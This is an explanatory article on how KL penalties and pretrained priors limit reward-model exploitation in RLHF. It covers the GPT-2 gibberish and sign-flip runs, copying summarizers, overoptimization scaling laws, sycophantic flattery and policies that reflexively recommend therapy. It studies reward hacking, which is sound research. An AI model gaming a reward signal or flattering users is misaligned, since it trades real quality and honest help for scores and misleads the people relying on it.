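# KL penalties and pretrained priors as safeguards against reward-model exploits in RLHF

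## How RLHF uses a pretrained model as an anchor

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their responses. It suits tasks nobody knows how to specify as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or summarizing an article well. Human raters compare responses, a second model (the reward model) learns from the comparisons to assign any response a score, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. The method became widely known with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and remains a standard stage in training AI assistants.

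The weak point of RLHF is the reward model, an approximation built from a limited set of comparisons. It gives high scores to some responses that no reader would value, including repeated words and gibberish. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, yet trained models seldom end up producing mostly these responses. The usual explanation is the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that anchors the model to the pretrained model it started from by penalizing it for drifting away.

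### From pretraining to policy training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Pretraining adjusts these probabilities to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then continued with state governors, executive orders and the calendar for 2009.

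Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model trains to predict them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the training sequence that became standard. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. It then collected rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and ran the final reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

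The reward model is itself a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points 88%. For each pair in which a rater chose response y_w over response y_l, the loss is

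−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected one scores well above the chosen one. It depends only on score differences between responses that raters compared, so nothing constrains the score of a string of random symbols, which raters hardly ever see. The comparisons are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

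In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is now a policy π, which assigns each prompt x a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y. In each training episode, the policy receives a prompt and produces one response, and the reward model returns one score.

RLHF has usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), to turn scores into changes to the model. A helper network estimates the expected score, and the advantage is the actual score minus this estimate. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and others less likely. PPO also clips the update, so that once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out no longer improves the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, training without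 clipping or any penalty averaged −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Training with clipping averaged 0.82.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the helper network. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expected score. A response's advantage is its score minus that average, commonly divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

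Clipping restrains each training step relative to the policy just before that step. Because this comparison point moves during training, many small steps in the same direction can still take the policy far from the pretrained model. Anchoring the policy to the pretrained model requires a separate term.

### KL divergence and the penalized reward

The anchor is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, usually after supervised fine-tuning. This copy is the reference policy, written ρ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from it:

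KL(π‖ρ) = the average of log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) over responses y drawn from π.

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. If the trained policy is twenty times as likely as the reference policy to write a given response, each sample of that response counts as log 20, or about 3 nats, in the average. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

The KL divergence is asymmetric because it averages over the trained policy's responses. It grows large when the trained policy favors something the reference policy rarely writes. A policy that only drops half of what the reference policy would have written has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.7 nats. Estimating the divergence takes little compute, since it only requires sampling a response from the trained policy and subtracting its log-probability under the reference policy from its log-probability under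 the trained policy. These log-probabilities are sums over tokens, so small shifts add up, and a difference of 0.1 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 100 tokens.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this measure in one of the first applications of RLHF to language models, following work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. They trained GPT-2 on the modified reward

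R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

The second term, averaged over the policy's responses, is β times the KL divergence. The coefficient β sets how many points of score a policy must gain to justify one more nat of divergence. Some runs used a fixed β, and others adjusted it during training to reach a chosen divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and relevant. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token, with their supervised model as the reference, expressly to limit overoptimization, where training keeps raising the score after real quality has begun to fall. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert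 still finds a KL penalty in most RLHF implementations, though some recent training drops it, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematical reasoning.

### The optimal policy and its Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a policy trained to the optimum without a KL penalty would produce only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The paper calls this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a flawless reward model, because a flawless reward also has a maximum, and it is undesirable because the model could no longer vary its responses.

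With the penalty the answer changes, and a short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the new one. Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. The task is to choose probabilities π(y), adding up to one, that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y)/ρ(y) ).

Add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

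r(y) − β( log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Solve for π(y), and gather everything that does not depend on y into a constant Z:

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

The objective is concave, so its stationary point is the maximum. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. When β is very large, this factor is close to one for every response, and the policy barely changes. As β approaches zero, the policy again collapses onto the highest-scoring responses.

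Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The pretrained model ρ is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. They make this exact by assuming that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r(y)) can be the probability that response y is "optimal". Conditioning the prior on optimality then yields the formula with β = 1. The penalized objective also equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Since log Z is fixed, maximizing the objective minimizes the KL divergence between the policy and the posterior. A tuned model can stay fluent because the distribution it is trained toward inherits its fluency from the prior.

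The posterior is only as reliable as the reward model that supplies its evidence, though. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, and they acknowledge that language models can exploit its errors. Their Bayesian reading also explains the effect of changing β. The factor exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, so halving β gives the evidence twice the weight, as if a second, independent reward model had returned the same score. They concede that the Bayesian view so far offers limited guidance on how much weight the evidence should get.

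*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every option a nonzero probability, the optimal policy given by the formula does too. The paper presents this as an advantage because it rules out total collapse. But a language model normally gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability, including gibberish, so the anchor can't rule out any response. It can only penalize the policy for making a response more likely than it was under the reference policy.

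### The price of a behavior

The KL divergence needed to make a behavior certain depends on how rare the behavior was in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy shows some behavior, such as opening with a compliment, in a fraction p of its responses. Of all the policies that always show it, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference keeps exactly those responses, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. Each remaining response becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so its log-ratio is log(1/p). The KL divergence is the average of these log-ratios, so it is also log(1/p) nats.

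Making a habit universal requires a KL divergence of 2.3 nats if the reference policy shows it in one response out of ten, and 6.9 nats if it shows it in one out of a thousand. Ten nats are enough for a behavior that appears once in about 22,000 responses (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026), which someone who read several hundred samples from the starting model would almost certainly not see. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to reach 10 nats in their sentiment experiment, on continuations only 24 tokens long.

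The KL penalty grows slowly, with the logarithm of an output's rarity under the pretrained model. A policy that always produces a one-in-a-trillion output incurs a penalty of 27.6 nats. This is twelve times the penalty for always producing a one-in-ten output, though the first output is a hundred billion times rarer.

Multiplying the KL divergence by β gives the penalty in points of reward. In their summarization runs, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and scaled the reward so that one point was one standard deviation of the scores on the reference policy's own samples. At those settings, the penalty for the one-in-a-trillion behavior is 2.8 points for news articles and 0.8 for Reddit posts. In theory, that is a small penalty for nonsense, though training may stop well short of the formal optimum.

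### A worked example

Suppose that, for some prompt, the reference policy gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.9, a flattering answer with probability 0.1, and gibberish with probability 10⁻¹². The reward model scores them 1, 2 and 10. The first two scores are plausible because raters like flattery, but the third is a gross error. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 9-point gap between gibberish and the ordinary answer implies odds of about 8,000 to 1 that a rater would prefer the gibberish.

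At β = 0.5, the exponents r/β are 2, 4 and 20. Multiplying each prior by e^(r/β) gives weights of 6.65 for ordinary answers, 5.46 for flattery and 0.0005 for gibberish. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives its share. At β = 0.25, the exponents double to 4, 8 and 40, and the weights become 49, 298 and about 235,000.

| Response | Prior probability | Reward | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.25 |
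|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 1 | 77% | 55% | 0.02% |
| Flattering | 0.1 | 2 | 23% | 45% | 0.13% |
| Gibberish | 10⁻¹² | 10 | 0.0000007% | 0.004% | 99.85% |
| KL divergence (nats) | | | 0.07 | 0.41 | 27.6 |

At the two stronger settings, the anchor keeps gibberish negligible because it was so rare at the start, even though the reward model overrates it far more than it overrates flattery. The anchor restrains flattery less because flattery was more common to begin with. Its share more than doubles at β = 1 and reaches almost half of all responses at β = 0.5. The formula also has no term for whether a response is actually good. If the response with prior 0.1 and reward 2 had been a truly better answer, its share would have risen by exactly as much, so a β high enough to hold flattery down would also hold down improvements of the same size.

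Between the last two columns, gibberish jumps from 0.3% of responses at β = 0.4 to 74% at β = 0.3. Turning wholly to gibberish gains 9 points over an ordinary answer but adds 27.6 nats of KL divergence, which carries a penalty of 11 points at β = 0.4 and only 8.3 at β = 0.3. Flattery increases gradually as β falls because its lead in score is a single point. Gibberish has a large lead and a tiny prior probability, and because the lead is divided by β inside an exponential, it outweighs the prior within a narrow range of β. A developer who lowered β from 1 to 0.5 and read a few thousand samples would see more compliments and probably no gibberish, and would have no warning that halving β again would turn most responses into gibberish.

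### Two kinds of exploit

Gibberish in this example is a degenerate output, a response that scores high although no reader would value it. Flattery is an in-distribution exploit, a response that is fluent and common in human writing but scores higher than it deserves. Lambert describes both as overoptimization, which ranges from repeated text, switches of language and excess special characters to verbose, confident or sycophantic answers. The anchor affects the two very differently because a pretrained model's prior comes from human writing, which contains little gibberish but a great deal of flattery, padding and misplaced confidence. A penalty based on that prior can therefore be strong against outputs that look nothing like human text but weak against faults that are common in it.

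It is unclear how long the anchor protects against degenerate outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective itself pushes a policy toward losing variety, and that the KL term only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. Exploits may follow the same pattern. The anchor might keep a policy writing recognizable text however hard it trains against a flawed reward model, or it might only delay the gibberish until optimization is stronger or β is smaller. The formula allows either outcome. Which one occurs depends on how rare the exploits are under the prior and how far the reward model overrates them, and developers seldom know either quantity before training.

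## GPT-2 in 2019 with the penalty on, off and sign-flipped

In an early test of the KL penalty, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 policies with and without it. A bug also led them to train one policy with the penalty working normally but the reward reversed.

### Anchoring before RLHF

The penalty came from earlier work on music and chatbots. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, started from a network that had learned to predict the next note of a melody, and whose tunes tended to wander. They wanted it to follow rules of music theory, but they warned that hand-made rewards often can't be trusted fully. Earlier researchers had used pretraining mainly as a starting point, which reinforcement learning then overwrote. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and trained a second network to maximize

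E[r]/c − KL(π‖ρ).

Multiplying this by c gives the penalized reward used in RLHF, with c in place of β. Raters found the new melodies more pleasing than the original network's. The same method produced a higher share of valid molecules when the network wrote chemical structures as text.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the objective to chatbots, which they rewarded for signs of approval such as cheerful replies and long conversations. They also split the penalty into two parts:

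−KL(π‖ρ) = E[log ρ(y|x)] + H(π).

The first term favors text to which the pretrained model assigns high probability. The second is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its output is. One of the GPT-2 runs kept only the entropy term.

### Fluent text under the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For the style tasks, they first fine-tuned it on BookCorpus, so the anchor was a model that continued stories. Labelers read a short excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the happiest or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. The team trained a reward model on about 5,000 of these choices and then trained the policy for 2 million episodes, about 400 for each human judgment.

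Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. The team therefore chose a target divergence, 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, and let a controller adjust β:

e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 e).

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. Clipping limits each change in β to 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The controller moves the policy back toward the target over many steps, but it does not prevent a single step from overshooting.

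The penalized policies wrote fluent prose. Labelers preferred the sentiment policy's continuations to the untuned model's for 88% of 1,024 excerpts, and the descriptive policy's for 86%. The labelers came from the same pool that supplied the training data, and Ziegler and colleagues caution that such a test can't show whether the labels captured what people care about. Collecting new labels during training made no difference on these tasks. A reward model trained only on the untuned model's text was good enough to guide a policy 6 to 10 nats away from that model.

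The samples also show how a policy uses its 10 nats of KL divergence. The paper prints nine continuations from the sentiment policy, for three story openings, and seven of them contain a smile, compared with none of the untuned model's nine. In one scene, three people walk up to a police counter, and the officer smiles at them in all three versions. The sample is small, and the labelers had asked for happy text, but it shows the policy repeatedly using an ordinary phrase that the reward favors.

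### Gibberish without it

The run without a penalty used a "mock sentiment" task, in which a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human labelers. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive, so this run is not directly comparable to the runs with human labels.

Without the penalty, the policy learned to repeat one string. The paper prints two continuations for each of three openings, including one about a woman's love for a man and another about a man who may have died on an exploding aircraft. All six continuations read "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The policy's average score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of positive text under the classifier.

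A second run replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus that held the policy's entropy near 30 nats. This kept the variety term from Jaques and colleagues' formula but dropped the term for likelihood under the pretrained model. Samples varied a little, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly", but they were still gibberish and also scored about +8.0. So variety alone doesn't keep a policy coherent, and the useful part of the KL penalty is the pretrained model's information about which strings people write.

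The cleanest comparison is with a policy trained on the same classifier with the penalty on. That policy wrote complete sentences, including one that mentions an officer's "friendly smile", but some of its text resembled the customer reviews the classifier was trained on. In a scene where a warrior rises to her feet, one continuation begins "I love this. I love this whole room." The penalty had removed the broken grammar but left a milder, fluent version of the same exploit. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices to this one for 77% of excerpts.

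Between these extremes, Ziegler and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Weaker penalties gave higher scores and less natural text. The team also used the formula for the optimal policy to estimate the best possible score at each KL divergence. After 2 million episodes, the trained policies scored well below this estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. Some of the restraint in the main experiments may therefore have come from stopping early.

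### A reversed reward with the anchor intact

During one sentiment run, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text. The intended objective was r − β log(π/ρ), and reversing all of it gives

−r + β log(π/ρ),

which rewards the policy for moving away from human text. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The second reversal canceled the first for that term, so the policy was effectively trained on

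−r − β log(π/ρ).

This last formula is an inference, because the team described the bug in a few sentences and did not publish the faulty objective. The team did report that the model optimized for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language, and only a penalty with its normal sign fits that result.

Labelers had to choose the most positive continuation but treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. A reward model trained on these choices gives explicit text some of its lowest scores. Reversing the sign made these the highest scores, and the policy soon wrote only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocuous.

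The model could also have produced explicit text while staying close to the pretrained model. The printed excerpts from BookCorpus include a scene in which a woman kneels behind a man with her hand on his bare back, and a model trained on such books will sometimes continue such a scene with explicit text. If one in a thousand samples were explicit, making every sample explicit would take a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, less than the 10 that the team allowed in its main sentiment experiment. The divergence in the faulty run is unknown.

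The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem only after the run had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggests letting any labeler halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can. This remedy assumes that labelers were reading the policy's output during training. If they were, their honest low ratings would have taught the reward model more precisely which text to avoid, and the reversed sign would have rewarded the policy for producing that text.

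The incident shows the KL penalty working, though it is usually cited as a warning about bugs. The reward favored the worst text available, and the penalty kept that text fluent. Without the second sign flip, the run would probably have produced nonsense too incoherent to be useful or offensive. Staying near human text keeps output readable, but whether it is kind or vile depends on the reward.

### The summarizer that copied

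In the summarization experiments, the penalty was active, people provided the labels, and no bug was involved. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the policy mostly copied whole sentences from its source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

According to OpenAI's figures, only about 4% of the sentences in the untuned model's Reddit summaries were copied from the source, and about 8% in its news summaries. If each sentence counts separately, the log(1/p) rule puts the KL from copying every sentence at roughly 3.3 nats per sentence for Reddit and 2.5 for news. At the β values the team used, the resulting penalty is 0.1 points of reward per sentence for Reddit and 0.25 for news. A modest preference for copying among labelers was enough to outweigh this penalty.

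Labelers chose the copied summaries over human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They liked the summaries from a crude program that copied the first three sentences even better. The researchers disagreed, finding the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They concluded that labelers, who wanted to work fast, had adopted the shortcut of selecting summaries that copied.

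Copying is a less clear-cut exploit than the gibberish because it made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset and found the copying policy accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 6 of each for the untuned model. They had instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying, so the policy may have copied because that was the easiest way to be accurate. But that can't explain why labelers preferred its summaries to accurate ones written by people.

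Fine-tuning GPT-2 on human summaries before applying reinforcement learning reduced copying. The resulting policy copied only 6% of sentences for Reddit and 30% for news. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model had copied about as often as the untuned one on Reddit and twice as often on news, so the lower rates aren't explained by copying being rarer at the start. The policy's summaries were also less accurate, and labelers preferred those of the policy that copied heavily.

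Collecting new labels throughout training did not help either. New comparisons can correct a reward model that mispredicts what labelers prefer, but here the error came from the labelers' own choices. A similar gap between approval and quality appeared in a released product in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

### Collapse despite the penalty

From November 2019 to January 2020, the independent writer and researcher Gwern used OpenAI's released code to train a small GPT-2 to compose folk tunes in a text notation. He describes the work in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. He thought the default penalty punished any departure from the starting model so harshly that the policy could hardly explore, so he cut the initial β from 0.15 to 0.02 and raised the KL target from 6 nats to 25.

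His KL target of 25 nats was higher than OpenAI's 6 but stricter per token. His tunes ran to 256 tokens, so the target allowed about 0.1 nats per token, compared with 0.25 for OpenAI's 24-token samples.

The policy nevertheless kept collapsing into tunes that repeated a note or short phrase to the end. Since Ziegler and colleagues had reported no such problem, Gwern went back to the stronger penalty. The policy still collapsed, but abruptly after a long steady period instead of gradually.

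This is evidence against the simplest account, in which a sufficiently strong KL penalty prevents degenerate output. One likely reason is that language models assign much higher probability to repetition than to random words. Gwern points out that models trained to predict text have long tended to fall into loops. Once a loop has begun, the pretrained model gives a high probability to its continuing. If that probability is 98% for each repeated token, 250 of them in a row add only about 5 nats to the KL divergence, so a repetitive tune can be worthless to a listener and still stay close to the pretrained model.

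Other causes are possible. Gwern trained on two consumer graphics cards in batches of 18 samples, compared with 512 in OpenAI's code, so each update was noisier. He mainly blamed the reward model, which had learned from 7,429 pairs that he rated by hand, plus many automatic ratings of broken samples. The summarizers had needed up to 60,000 comparisons. He was also comparing whole tunes that had nothing in common, so each comparison provided less information than a choice between two endings for the same passage.

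He tried to repair the reward model by labeling the collapsed tunes as bad and retraining it. That fixed that pattern, but a day or two later the next run would settle on a new one, usually a little more complex. He stopped the final run before he expected it to collapse and compared its tunes blind with those of the untuned model. He preferred the trained policy's tune in 93 of 210 pairs.

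## Measuring overoptimization against a known reward

The GPT-2 experiments compared finished policies, so they did not show how quality changes as a policy trains harder against the same reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained summarizers with different KL penalties and had people judge each one.

### Summaries under weaker penalties

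The team, again at OpenAI, first addressed the labeling problem that had led the earlier summarizer to copy. It trained its labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their choices. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters then wrote summaries of Reddit posts that labelers preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. Labelers preferred the summaries from a model ten times larger, with supervised training only, 43% of the time.

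To test overoptimization, the team trained policies against an earlier version of the reward model at a range of β values. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the reward model kept predicting better summaries while labelers liked them less, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

One of these policies ended 250 nats from the reference policy. Its summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so it had moved more than 5 nats per token, compared with about 0.4 in the GPT-2 sentiment runs. All eight printed samples follow a single template, whether the post is about taking up gymnastics, a landlord who won't fix a fridge or a girlfriend's ex. In each, something is "negatively effecting" something else, the writer begs for help with "pls", and there is a run of three question marks. Unlike the GPT-2 gibberish, the samples are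 still recognizably about the posts, but they are poor summaries. The policy was trained with the same kind of KL penalty as the good summarizers, but its β was too small.

### Reward and the square root of KL

Human judgments are expensive, and each point on such a curve needs many of them. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used a cheaper check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores fell behind, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors peculiar to the first. Larger reward models were more robust. The check can't reveal errors that the two models share, and models trained on the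 same labelers' judgments may well share some.

Bai and colleagues also noticed that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. They explain this by considering a small change of size ε in the policy. The starting model was never optimized for reward, so reward should change in proportion to ε. The KL divergence is zero when ε is zero and can't be negative, so it starts at a minimum and grows with ε². The gain in reward is therefore proportional to √KL, and doubling it takes four times the divergence.

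They trained with a β of only 0.001. Since the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward, and they write that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Overoptimization still appeared, but the text remained fluent. Many of their earlier policies responded to any hint of displeasure by recommending therapy or professional help.

### A reward model in place of people

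Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated human judgment to avoid its cost. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This gold reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of these labels. They could then optimize a policy against a proxy and measure the policy's gold score at any point. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

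"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests two optimization methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. The PPO runs use a KL penalty in only one experiment. Best-of-n draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but the selected responses follow a new distribution, which has a KL divergence from the starting policy's.

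Stiennon and colleagues had given the formula for it, and the derivation is short. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n u^(n−1). So best-of-n makes the response n u^(n−1) times as likely as before, and the log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over the winners is −1/n, which gives

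KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the initial policy is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so taking sixty times as many samples adds only about four nats. Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the initial policy. A response with a prior probability of 10⁻¹² has a probability of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ at n = 60,000, however highly the proxy scores it.

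### Two fitted laws

With d = √KL, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly further optimization undoes the gain. Both depend on the reward model and its data. The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives extrapolated worse.

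The first function peaks at d = a/(2b), where its derivative, a − 2bd, is zero. The gold score there is a²/(4b), and it returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. The second function peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where its derivative, a − b log d − b, is zero. The gold score there is bd, and it returns to zero at about 2.7 times that d, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

For an example with invented coefficients, let a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

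| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 1.40 |

Best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to reach a KL divergence of 25 nats, so in practice it stops near its peak. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In this example, its peak is broad. A policy at half or twice the ideal KL divergence loses little gold reward, and the whole gain disappears only at 403 nats. But the proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer without a gold model sees no sign that the peak has passed.

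Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. This is evidence that the formula extrapolates, but only from 6 to 10 nats of KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and far more before overoptimization lowers that score. When the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods look much more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reaches a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had likewise found that best-of-n and PPO summaries with the same average reward were about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the starting model. A limit of 10 nats therefore restricts reinforcement learning much more than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods, since a policy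 can drift in ways that affect neither score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal.

### Why the gold score falls

Plain noise in the reward model would not produce this decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings an average of Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold. With equal variances, that is half a point. The proxy score overstates the gains, but the gold score still rises with it.

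The gold score did fall, so either the noise has a different distribution, which the next section examines, or the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the text that trained the proxy. Gao and colleagues favor the second explanation and attribute most of the coefficient b to it. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. An anchor that keeps the policy near familiar text can reduce these errors, but it doesn't reduce noise within that text.

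### The penalty as early stopping

The curves so far come from reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. For the remaining experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size and varied the penalty.

At any given KL divergence, the penalized policies reached higher proxy scores than the unpenalized one, but their gold scores were no better. With a stronger penalty, a run followed the same curve of gold score against KL but leveled off sooner, at a smaller divergence. Gao and colleagues compare this to early stopping, in which a developer ends training before quality declines.

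The higher proxy score is expected in theory, because the penalized objective favors the policy with the most proxy reward for its KL divergence and so discourages changes that increase KL without raising the score. If the saved KL had gone into real improvements, the gold score would have risen too. It did not, so the extra proxy reward reflected no real improvement, and the gap between the two scores was larger with the penalty than without it.

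In this experiment, the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved from the pretrained model but had no measurable effect on the direction it moved. This fits poorly with the usual account, in which staying close to the pretrained model steers the policy toward earning reward through real quality. The penalty can still be useful, because a penalized run settles at some distance and stays there, while early stopping requires someone to pick the right moment. But if the penalty is too weak, the run settles beyond the peak in real quality, as the 250-nat summarizer shows, and finding the right β takes the same knowledge of real quality as choosing when to stop.

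There are two reasons for caution about this result. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings, and they had seen some evidence that this finding in particular was sensitive to such settings. Even in their runs without a KL penalty, PPO's limit on each update indirectly slowed drift from the starting model. They say they do not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Because the update limit was present with and without the penalty, the experiment can't show what would happen if both were removed.

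Lambert says the opposite in his textbook, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though it may take more training steps to reach that distance. He cites no experiment, so Gao and colleagues' single sweep is the better evidence. A later section covers a 2026 sweep with LLM judges that is also relevant to this question.

### Larger models and more comparisons

In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could treat *a* as constant across proxy sizes, while *b* fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. A larger proxy therefore left the early gains unchanged but delayed and softened the decline. Larger reward models are not always safer, however. When Stiennon and colleagues compared a post's title with the same title written twice, their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the single title 85% of the time and their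 6.7-billion-parameter model only 58%.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on overoptimization, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a proxy's weak points sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Because the comparison covers only two sizes, a factor of five apart, it is weak evidence about policies hundreds of times larger.

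More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, whereas training four times on the same 2,000 did not improve them at all. Gao and colleagues found no clean law relating the coefficients to the amount of data.

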